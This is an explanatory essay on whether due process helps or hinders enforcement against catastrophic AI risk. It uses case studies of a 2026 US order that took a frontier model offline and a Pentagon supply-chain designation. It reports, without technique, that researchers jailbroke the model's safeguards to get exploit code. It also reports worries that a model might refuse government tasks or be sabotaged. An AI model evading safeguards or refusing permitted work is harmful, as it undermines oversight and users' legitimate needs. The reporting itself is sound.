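# Does due process help or hinder enforcement against catastrophic AI risk?

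## What is due process, and why is it disputed for AI enforcement?

Due process means the protections that a public body owes anyone it acts against: notice of the case, the evidence behind it, a chance to answer, an impartial decision-maker, reasons for the decision and an appeal. In the United States the phrase comes from the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the Constitution, which bar the government from taking life, liberty or property without it. British courts call it natural justice or procedural fairness, and Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees many of the same protections.

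How much due process AI enforcement should include is a newer question. Some researchers and officials fear that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developers' control. Here, catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on that scale, which nobody could undo or compensate for afterwards. An enforcement body, meaning any national or international authority with power to stop or penalise dangerous AI work, would have to act before the harm occurred. It would therefore often have incomplete evidence and face a company or government that denies the danger.

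The problem became practical in June 2026, when a US order led the American company Anthropic to take its model Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide for nineteen days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) and other critiques objected less to the government having such a power than to the lack of any public procedure for using it.

### The parts of due process and what each one costs

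Discussions of due process often start from a list that Henry Friendly, a US appeals judge, drew up in 1975. As Ballotpedia reproduces it, the list includes an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, a chance to argue against it, knowledge of the opposing evidence, the right to call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's, and representation by a lawyer. Each item takes time, and most reveal information to the party facing the action.

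A hypothetical case makes the drawbacks easier to see. A company is training a frontier model, which involves running thousands of chips for weeks to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. With four weeks of the run left, an employee secretly sends the enforcement body test results suggesting that the half-trained model can already guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The body wants the company to pause the run.

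*Notice* comes first. It must let the recipient work out what the government proposes and what the recipient can do to prevent it, according to Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, a guide to the US Constitution. Drafting a notice might take a day. But if it arrives before the order takes effect, a company that wants to evade the order could use the time to copy its model's weights to a data centre abroad.

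*Disclosure of the evidence* is harder. The company cannot rebut test results it has not seen. But the results may reveal which employee leaked them, the test questions would let the company train its model to pass the next round, and a full record of the model's answers might amount to instructions for making the virus. Removing the dangerous parts could take several days. The body could also rely on closed evidence, which the decision-maker sees but the company sees only in summary or not at all. This keeps the sensitive material secret but makes it harder for the company to respond.

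The *hearing* lets the company respond. Davis, in *The Requirement of Opportunity to Be Heard in the Administrative Process*, describes its purpose as practical, because the parties supply information and arguments that the agency lacks and test the material it plans to act on. In the invented case, the company might know that the employee ran the tests on a version without its usual safeguards, or that the model's instructions contain an error that would ruin the virus. A hearing doesn't need a courtroom. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for fining providers of general-purpose AI models, gives a provider at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing. In the invented case, 21 days would take up three of the four weeks left. A good defence may also require the company to describe training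 methods that its rivals would want.

An *impartial decision-maker* is someone who did not build the case. That person has to read the file from the beginning, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. People who understand frontier training well have often worked for one of the companies that do it. The review might add two or three days if a panel is already on standby, or weeks if it isn't.

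Written *reasons* might add a day or two. If the body publishes them, other developers learn what is prohibited, but people looking for a model that can make viruses can use them too. An *appeal* to a court can take months and exposes the same sensitive file to more people. A *stay* suspends the measure while someone is challenging it. It reveals no information, but it can defeat an order to stop training, because the company can resume and finish the run before the judges rule.

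If the enforcement body has to complete every step before it can pause a training run, the run will finish first. Most of that delay comes from the order of the steps, which lawmakers can change.

### Three choices that the debate runs together

People who argue about due process for AI often have different questions in mind: whether the accused gets a hearing at all, whether the hearing comes before or after the enforcement measure, and whether an appeal suspends the measure. A legislature can settle each of these separately. The encyclopedia entry *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil* likewise separates whether any process is due from what process is due, and treats the timing of a hearing as part of the second question.

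A prior hearing gives the accused a chance to answer before a measure takes effect. American courts have often required one. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down Florida and Pennsylvania laws that let officials seize household goods at a seller's request before the buyer had any chance to object. The usual argument for holding the hearing after the measure takes effect is urgency. In 1908, the same court had accepted that Chicago could destroy rotten food first and face the owner's challenge afterwards.

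An interim order lets a body act before it has decided a case, and holds until it decides. The European Commission can order one against an AI provider before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests an infringement. In the invented case, a body with this power could pause the run tonight and hear the company next week. The company would lose a week of computing time, and it would face officials who had already committed themselves and might find it awkward to admit that they had stopped a harmless project. An expiry date helps with the second problem, and the Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders lapse after thirty days unless the government renews them on new evidence.

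Legal systems also differ on whether a measure stays in force while it is being challenged in court. Under Article 278 of the treaty text published by the European Union (2016), a challenge before the EU's Court of Justice does not suspend the disputed act, though the court may order a suspension if circumstances require it. In Germany, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Code of Administrative Court Procedure (VwGO)*, legal action against an official measure generally does suspend it, unless a law or an administrative order lifts the suspension. In the US, most foreigners who challenged a deportation order in court could automatically stay in the country while the case ran until Congress reversed the default in 1996. They now have to ask the court for a stay.

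In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court said that a judge deciding such a request should consider whether the challenger has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, how badly a stay would hurt others, and where the public interest lies. Nobody has a right to a stay, even if they face irreparable injury. For the paused training run, the judge would have to form a view within days about a technical dispute that experts had not settled.

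A company can have a full hearing and appeal while its training is halted. Some people who say they oppose due process for AI enforcement oppose only hearings before enforcement and automatic stays, and some defenders of due process would accept a prompt hearing after enforcement.

### Which measures a body can take back

The case for a prior hearing also depends on the measure the body proposes, since some are easy to reverse if they prove mistaken.

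| Measure | What the body can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Pause order | Training can resume from a saved copy | Lost weeks, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
| Recall of a released model | The provider can switch a hosted model back on | Customers who have moved elsewhere |
| Loss of access to chips | Access, or money to replace the chips | Projects that died for lack of computing power |
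| Fine | The money, with interest | Very little, unless the fine ruined the company |
| Sanctions on a state | Trade and technology, on paper at once | Broken commercial ties, and perhaps the state's membership of the regime |

Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, points out that a switch-off power works fully only on hosted models, which run on a vendor's own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and no authority can recall those copies. The decision that matters for an open-weight model therefore comes before release, and a hearing must end by then to be of any use.

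A fine, by contrast, does not by itself stop a dangerous activity, so an enforcement body loses little by holding a hearing first. If the danger is growing in the meantime, the body can address it with an interim order and leave the fine until after the hearing.

### Two kinds of error

An enforcement body can act against activity that was not in fact dangerous (a wrongful stop, or false positive) or fail to act against activity that was (a missed danger, or false negative). Ordinary regulators regularly make both mistakes, and courts and insurers remedy much of the damage. With catastrophic risk, only a wrongful stop can be remedied. A government can pay a company for idle chips, but nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic that killed a large part of the population.

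Let *p* be the probability that the activity is dangerous, *W* the harm from a wrongful stop and *M* the harm from a missed danger. If the body wants only to minimize expected harm, it should stop the activity when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is when *p* is larger than *W* / (*W* + *M*). That threshold is one half if both errors are equally harmful, and about one in a thousand if a missed danger is a thousand times as harmful as a wrongful stop.

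That is a strong argument for acting early, but a body that regularly acts on one-in-a-thousand suspicions will be wrong nearly every time. Nearly every company it stops will have a real grievance and will need a way to show that the suspicion was false and get back to work. Nobody can measure *M* with confidence, so an official who is free to choose its value can justify almost any order.

A wrongful stop can also do harm, and can even add to the danger. Maldonado cites British lawmakers who say hospitals were among the users of Fable 5 when it went offline. She adds that if other models can already do the same dangerous thing, a restriction doesn't improve security and pushes users towards models that no US authority can patch or switch off.

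### The two views

People who think due process hinders enforcement object first to delay. A training run lasts weeks or months and a contested case can last years, so a company that expects to lose can still gain from the delay by suing. Rich companies can afford a lot of this strategic litigation. Outside AI, Bagley (2019) argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that accumulated procedure slows American agencies and favours the status quo. When the risk is catastrophic, keeping the status quo for another month may be the mistake that the enforcement body exists to prevent. Each hearing also exposes sensitive material to more lawyers, experts and clerks, any of whom may leak it.

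Those who think that process helps reply that an enforcement body can see very little on its own. It depends on companies to report their own failures, and the Atlantic Council warns that they may stop sharing if their disclosures can be used to trigger enforcement against them. Supporters also cite research on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, which the psychologist Tom Tyler links to people's willingness to obey. In The Regulatory Review's *Creating Trusted Regulatory Policy*, the psychologist E. Allan Lind and the economist Christiane Arndt-Bascle report that people more readily accept even decisions that burden them when they feel heard and respected, see no bias and get an explanation. Supporters add that hearings catch mistakes, because the company knows its own model best. They also argue that catastrophic risk calls for a regime that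 lasts decades, and that one known for arbitrary orders may not survive its first defeat in court or the next change of government.

### Why a state is a different kind of defendant

Most of this assumes that the accused is a company. A company can sue, lobby or threaten to move abroad, but as long as it stays in a country, courts and police there can make it obey the law. A state, by contrast, belongs to an international regime because it agreed to, and it can usually leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START, the 1991 arms-reduction treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty limiting AI. Either side could withdraw from START on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Russia later suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, and alleged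 that the United States had broken the terms.

A fair hearing therefore has an extra use when the accused is a state, because a government that can contest an accusation inside the regime has less excuse to leave. But warning a state can also do far more harm than warning a company. A company with four weeks' warning can finish one training run, while a government can use that time to hide chips, expel inspectors and have its security services look for the informant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes possible limits on yearly chip production to keep a country that withdraws from achieving "breakout", which means quickly building an AI far beyond human ability before anyone else can stop it.

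## What happened when the US government sanctioned an AI company without a prior hearing?

The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026 before giving it a formal chance to answer. In March the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a risk to military supply chains. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models over a reported flaw in their safeguards. Only the June order was about a dangerous capability, and that dispute ended in negotiation. Anthropic took the Pentagon dispute to court, but it was about the terms of a military contract, so what judges have said about due process here comes from a case that wasn't about catastrophic risk.

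### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

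By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* uses unnamed sources on both sides to reconstruct what followed. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials and Anthropic talked on Friday, and at about 5.30 pm the company received a letter placing both models under export controls. By about 10 pm, roughly a day after Amazon's warning, users had lost access to Fable 5.

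The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, though the order didn't formally require that. The company said that officials had cited national security without identifying a specific concern.

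The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main authority over exports with both civilian and military uses. Under that law, Commerce can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. It has regularly sent these "is informed" letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

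A private letter makes sense for that purpose, since a public one might prompt the customer to look for another supplier. Fable 5 was a much odder target because it was already on sale around the world, and the restriction applied to everyone without US nationality. Nolan (2026) reports in *A warning from Amazon* that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

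### Whose word the June account rests on

The two sides agree on that outline. Much of the rest comes from one side only, or from people who wouldn't give their names.

| Disputed point | Who vouches for it | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic got 90 minutes to withdraw the models and no details of the threat | An unnamed source on Anthropic's side, to Axios and to Nolan | Officials describe hours of talks before the order |
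| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5 | The White House adviser David Sacks | Politico reported that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow |
| Officials knew of the release date and didn't object | A source close to Anthropic, to Axios | None in the same report |
| Amazon gave its views on the model because the government asked | An unnamed source, to Politico | Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks |
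| The US government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass | Unnamed sources, to Semafor, which said it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion | Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with it |

The claims in the first two rows may both be true. Officials could have spent the morning urging Anthropic to withdraw the model while telling it too little to judge whether it should. A one-page notice describing the flaw and how the company could avoid the order would have left a record of who asked for what.

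The government's reasons also come mostly from unnamed people. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because none surpassed Mythos. The official said a model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen its own defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

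There is a reasonable argument in this. If safeguards are all that keeps a Mythos-level hacking tool out of the public's hands, a known way around them matters even if it hasn't yet produced anything very harmful. Someone else may find a way to extend it to do more harm, and officials can't know how long that will take when deciding whether to act.

Anthropic replies that the breach exposed nothing dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small breach lets through only harmless material, and it says Amazon's technique got no further than this safety margin. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

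Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she gave the result some support by telling Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Her view is more credible than the company's, although Anthropic chose her as a reader. Anyone with Amazon's prompts could also easily check the claim about weaker models by running the prompts on older models and comparing the answers. The government hasn't said that it made this comparison before it sent the letter.

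### How the order ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

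Anthropic had trained a new classifier by then. The company says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The public learned of that finding from Anthropic. If the company reported it accurately, one part of the Commerce Department thought well of safeguards that another part had treated as an emergency.

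The company also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had worked with the government on testing before, so only some of this was new.

It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

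- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks for which the technique works.
- *Ease of weaponization* depends on how much skill and how many attempts it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

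If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because other models gave the same answers. A shared scale could help with due process as well as engineering, because an enforcement body could announce in advance the score at which it would act, and a company could quickly contest a score without arguing about national security in general. However, the draft that Anthropic described in June sets no such threshold for governments, and it would grade the products of the companies writing it.

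### Critics of the June order

People who agree on little else objected to the sanction. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes any system in which companies need government approval to release a model. But he thinks such a system would have been better than what happened to Fable 5, because an agency working under a statute would have had to publish its reasons and let the company appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. An executive order issued ten days earlier had described federal testing of frontier models as voluntary, and Londoño argues that companies now know they may face retaliation if they decline testing.

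Just Security was more concerned with what others could learn from the order, and urged Commerce to explain the threat, what Anthropic had to do to remove it, and whether other models had similar weaknesses. Without that information, a rival developer whose model had the same flaw would not know to fix it. Secrecy reduces safety here, which people who see procedure only as an obstacle tend to overlook.

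Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that other people can unplug infrastructure they control. The European complaint was more about foreign users losing a service overnight than about Anthropic's rights. A hearing for the company would not have given those users a say.

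### The Pentagon's designations

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The terms of use for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it didn't consider Claude safe for either purpose.

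On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models. Anthropic refused. In a social media post on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters formally designating it a supply chain risk, each under a different law.

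One letter relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. The law requires internal checks, such as a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but not advance notice to the supplier. Anthropic challenged this letter and the two social media announcements in a federal trial court in California.

The other letter relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an agency head must normally notify the supplier and let it respond before deciding to exclude it. But if the agency head determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, he can temporarily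 delay the notice. He must then give notice and a chance to respond "as soon as practicable" after dealing with the urgent interest.

This is close to what many people want for AI enforcement, which is to act first and hold a hearing later. Its two weaknesses are that the official who wants to act also decides whether the matter is urgent, and that "as soon as practicable" sets no fixed deadline. A court can review the decision, but the exclusion can apply in the meantime.

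### Judge Lin's rulings

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled first. On 26 March, her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) blocked the first designation and the two wider bans until she could decide the case fully. She found that the government had probably violated due process because Anthropic had no notice and no chance to respond before the measures took effect.

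Lin reached that view using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. Under that test, a judge weighs what the affected party stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of more procedure. Lin accepted that the government could act before a hearing in a real emergency, such as to freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group moves it. She saw no emergency here because the Pentagon had worked under the disputed terms for over a year and planned to take six months to remove Claude from its systems.

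The risk of a mistake was real. The designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led many of the negotiations with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic first saw the memo when the government filed it in court. It replied with evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. Michael didn't dispute this, and the government's lawyer said he was unaware of any evidence that Anthropic could change its products without the Pentagon's consent.

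In her final decision on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin ruled that the government had violated due process. She had previously said only that it likely had. By then the government had abandoned its claim about access to running models and argued mainly that it couldn't trust the company. Secrecy didn't explain the lack of notice either, since the government had filed its entire record on the public docket.

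She relied on a decision that the D.C. Circuit itself had made nine days earlier, in a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The court held that, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must notify an organisation before labelling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. This matters when drawing lessons about safety enforcement from the case, because she was judging officials who, in her view, did not really believe the danger they described. Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

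### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the request for a rehearing

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing military purchases during an active conflict. Anthropic therefore had an injunction in California but remained excluded under the law behind the second designation.

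On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process because it promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest them.

Formally, both courts can be right, because they applied different laws and Lin was also judging two bans for which the government offered no internal hearing at any stage. But they differ on the central question. Lin held that when nothing was urgent, a chance to appeal afterwards could not make up for the missing notice, while Katsas and Rao accepted an immediate exclusion with a hearing afterwards.

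Lin and the majority in Washington also saw the danger differently. Lin considered sabotage that would require a hidden way into the Pentagon's systems, which Anthropic doesn't have. The majority worried about the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. These had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users wanted, and a model can refuse a task without anyone at the company intervening. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed using Claude in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

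A prior hearing would probably have defeated the claim about hidden access. Anthropic might still have lost its contracts, because the worry about refusals would have remained. The Pentagon could also have stopped buying Claude without labelling the company, as Lin emphasised.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she argued Anthropic met the definition, but it seems to have left out a "not", since that argument would have supported the majority's result. If so, she would have decided the case on the limits of the Pentagon's power, regardless of what hearing the company received.

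On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who backed the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

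### Speed, accuracy and trust

Skipping the hearing saved time in June. The government went from a warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, and even a 48-hour deadline for a written reply would have added two days. Those two days could have mattered a great deal if the bypass had unlocked the model's full hacking ability. But an interim order with a reply due early the next week would have been just as fast, and it would have given Anthropic a fixed date to present its comparison with weaker models.

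The Pentagon gained much less by skipping a hearing. It was giving itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it could have spent two weeks hearing the company first. The California lawsuit suggests how long that might have taken. The government's filing, with Michael's memo attached, was due on 17 March and Anthropic's answer on 20 March. The government responded by the morning of 24 March, and Lin held a hearing that afternoon. The Pentagon's later review was slower. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit on 4 June, three months after the exclusion began, that it had received a decision on reconsideration.

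The March case offers the firmer evidence on accuracy. The government dropped its main technical claim once the company could answer it, so at least that part of the designation was a mistake that an earlier exchange could have caught. It is harder to say whether the Fable 5 order was a wrongful stop. Public evidence suggests that the order prevented little, but no independent body ever ruled on it. The fact that the government lifted the order doesn't settle the question, because it would presumably have done so after a successful fix whether or not the original danger was serious.

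Murphy's warning about trust hasn't clearly come true. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to share more with the government. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove observes that the threat of another shutdown would have hung over the sale. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies would no longer dare to cross the White House. Cooperation out of fear and cooperation out of trust look much alike from the outside, but they would differ when a company found a flaw that nobody else knew about and had to decide whether to report it.

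The March dispute also made the June order less credible. Some observers suspected that the order was a second round of retaliation, and Sacks had to deny it. If the administration was acting in good faith, published reasons or a finding by someone outside the dispute would have helped show that.

Both cases involve the same company and the same administration, within a few months of each other and with considerable personal hostility. Anthropic supports AI regulation and switched off its models within hours of the June letter. A less cooperative developer might have used any warning to evade the order, and a foreign government might have ignored the letter. The public never learned of a catastrophe that either measure averted, so neither case can show how much harm a hearing would do when the danger is real.

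## Do hearings and appeals let companies and states stall enforcement?

A company less cooperative than Anthropic might contest every order regardless of the merits, because each day of delay earns it money. American scholars have argued for decades about how much procedure slows government down, but most of their evidence concerns how agencies write rules. Workplace inspections are closer to AI enforcement, and there the delay depends largely on whether a company has to obey an order while contesting it.

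### Bagley's case against procedure

Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that every procedure the law requires takes staff time that an agency could have spent on its main job. Procedures that each look reasonable can cripple an agency when legislators and judges impose many of them. The resulting delay is often longer than the tasks themselves would take, because each task has to wait for managers who already oversee too many projects.

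Opponents can use the delay to lobby the agency, Congress and the White House, and to wait for an election or a new agency head. Bagley thinks the political opportunity for any complicated action is usually brief, so delay can defeat an action even if no one rules that the agency was wrong.

Courts can also stop an agency outright. Bagley reports that about one in three challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground. The prospect of a lawsuit affects even agencies that nobody sues, since they avoid or soften actions likely to provoke one and spend time preparing the rest to withstand judicial review. An AI enforcement body might send a letter expressing concern when its staff had wanted a pause order, and statistics on appeals would not show this.

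Bagley thinks lawyers greatly exaggerate their two usual defences of procedure, that it makes agencies legitimate and that it keeps industry from capturing them. In a shorter version of his article for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he points out that the Federal Reserve and the military escape most of the usual procedural rules and still have high public confidence. On capture, he cites a study of 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution, in which industry submitted 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%. Procedures most benefit those who can afford to use them, and few organisations can afford more lawyers than a leading AI company.

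Bagley would still keep some procedure, including a duty to give reasons for major actions and some targeted review by judges. He also writes mostly about rules for whole industries. A company ordered to switch off its product has a stronger claim to a hearing than one of several hundred companies commenting on a draft rule. The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 1915, when it held that Denver's property owners had no right to individual hearings about a valuation increase that applied to all of them.

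Early published responses to Bagley's article were mostly favorable. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, agrees with Bagley and adds that the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies operate, should determine what procedures agencies must follow now. That text is brief, and judges added many of the later requirements. Jeffrey Pojanowski, who reviewed the article for the legal journal Jotwell, also welcomed it, though he is more open than Bagley to requiring Congress to approve major rules. He expected resistance from opponents of big government, who may value procedure because it slows the state, and from defenders of the procedures that judges have added.

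Bagley discusses an objection by the law professor Aaron Nielson, who argues that companies may invest more in complying with a rule that is hard to repeal because they can expect it to last. An AI developer, for example, might pay for expensive protection of its model weights only if it expected the requirement to survive the next election. Bagley replies that this works only under narrow conditions, and that an agency could often get the same result by ordering the investment.

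### How much procedure slows agencies

Researchers have tested part of Bagley's case, known as the ossification thesis. It holds that since the mid-1970s courts, Congress and the White House have imposed so many requirements on rulemaking that agencies struggle to finish a rule. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, used 2,792 rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990 to compare the periods before and after the mid-1970s.

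| Interior Department rules | Up to 1975 | From 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Final rules finished within about 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final rules finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and only 17 rules in the whole collection took five years or more. Rulemaking had slowed, but it was far from stopping. Some of the extra time may have gone into better explanations. A typical final rule in 1959 dismissed all public comments in one sentence that didn't describe them or indicate whether there were any.

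Other studies also found less delay than the theory predicts. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) studied federal rules from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might speed rules up, although the effect weakened or reversed as a proposal aged. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes earlier research on 150 environmental rules, which found almost no relationship between White House review and how long a rule took. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and concluded that people may also exaggerate procedural delay in the states. The survey relies on officials' accounts of their own agencies, which may be flattering.

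Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, strongly disagrees. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he gives more weight to the many specialists in particular agencies who consider ossification a serious problem. Bagley adds that the Interior study counts everyday rules alongside the few with large economic effects, which are the ones that worry critics. An agency might also issue many weak rules because it expects a lawsuit over a strong one. Perhaps the number of rules should have grown even faster, given how much technology changed over those forty years.

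The study's own data give these critics some support. After 1974, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but slightly less than 60% of its endangered species rules. Those rules often involve difficult science and opponents with a lot to lose, as decisions about frontier AI would. The Yackees also acknowledge that they can't count rules that an agency never dared to propose.

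Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst studied a more worrying example from car safety. The federal road safety agency lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall. It largely gave up writing rules in advance and turned to recalling cars after defects appeared. An AI regulator that did the same would often act only after the harm it was supposed to prevent had happened.

These studies suggest that procedure delays ordinary rules by months and rarely stalls them for years. This is reassuring about government in general but much less so about AI, because a training run can finish in weeks, while the Yackees treat two years as a reasonable time for making a rule. None of the studies measured how quickly an agency could stop a particular company.

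### When stalling pays

A company might appeal an enforcement order even when it is certain to lose, because it can continue the banned activity if the appeal suspends the order. If that activity earns *v* dollars a day and the appeal lasts *T* days, the company earns an extra *v* × *T* dollars.

If delay earns a company $20 million a day, a 200-day appeal earns it $4 billion. If it is then fined $1.5 billion for continuing during the appeal, about the EU's maximum for an AI provider with $50 billion in annual turnover, it still gains $2.5 billion before legal costs. Any appeal longer than 75 days would earn more than the fine. If the company instead owes the fine for its original breach, whether or not it appeals, the fine does nothing to discourage stalling, and only legal costs reduce the $4 billion gain.

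If the order stays in force during the appeal, the activity remains halted and the company gains nothing from delay. It may still appeal, because winning would let it restart, but it will want a quick ruling. If it has a 10% chance of overturning an order that would otherwise last another year after the ruling, the appeal is worth about $730 million on average, so a rich company would willingly pay the legal fees.

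The rule that removes the gain from stalling also makes a wrongful stop more expensive:

| | Order suspended during the appeal | Order in force during the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The activity was dangerous | The company earns $4 billion and the danger continues for 200 days | The company earns nothing and the danger stops |
| The activity was harmless | The company loses only its legal costs | The company loses $4 billion of earnings |

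In the bottom right case, delay benefits officials who don't want to admit a mistake. A deadline for the decision would limit the harmless company's losses, since a 20-day appeal would cost it $400 million instead of $4 billion.

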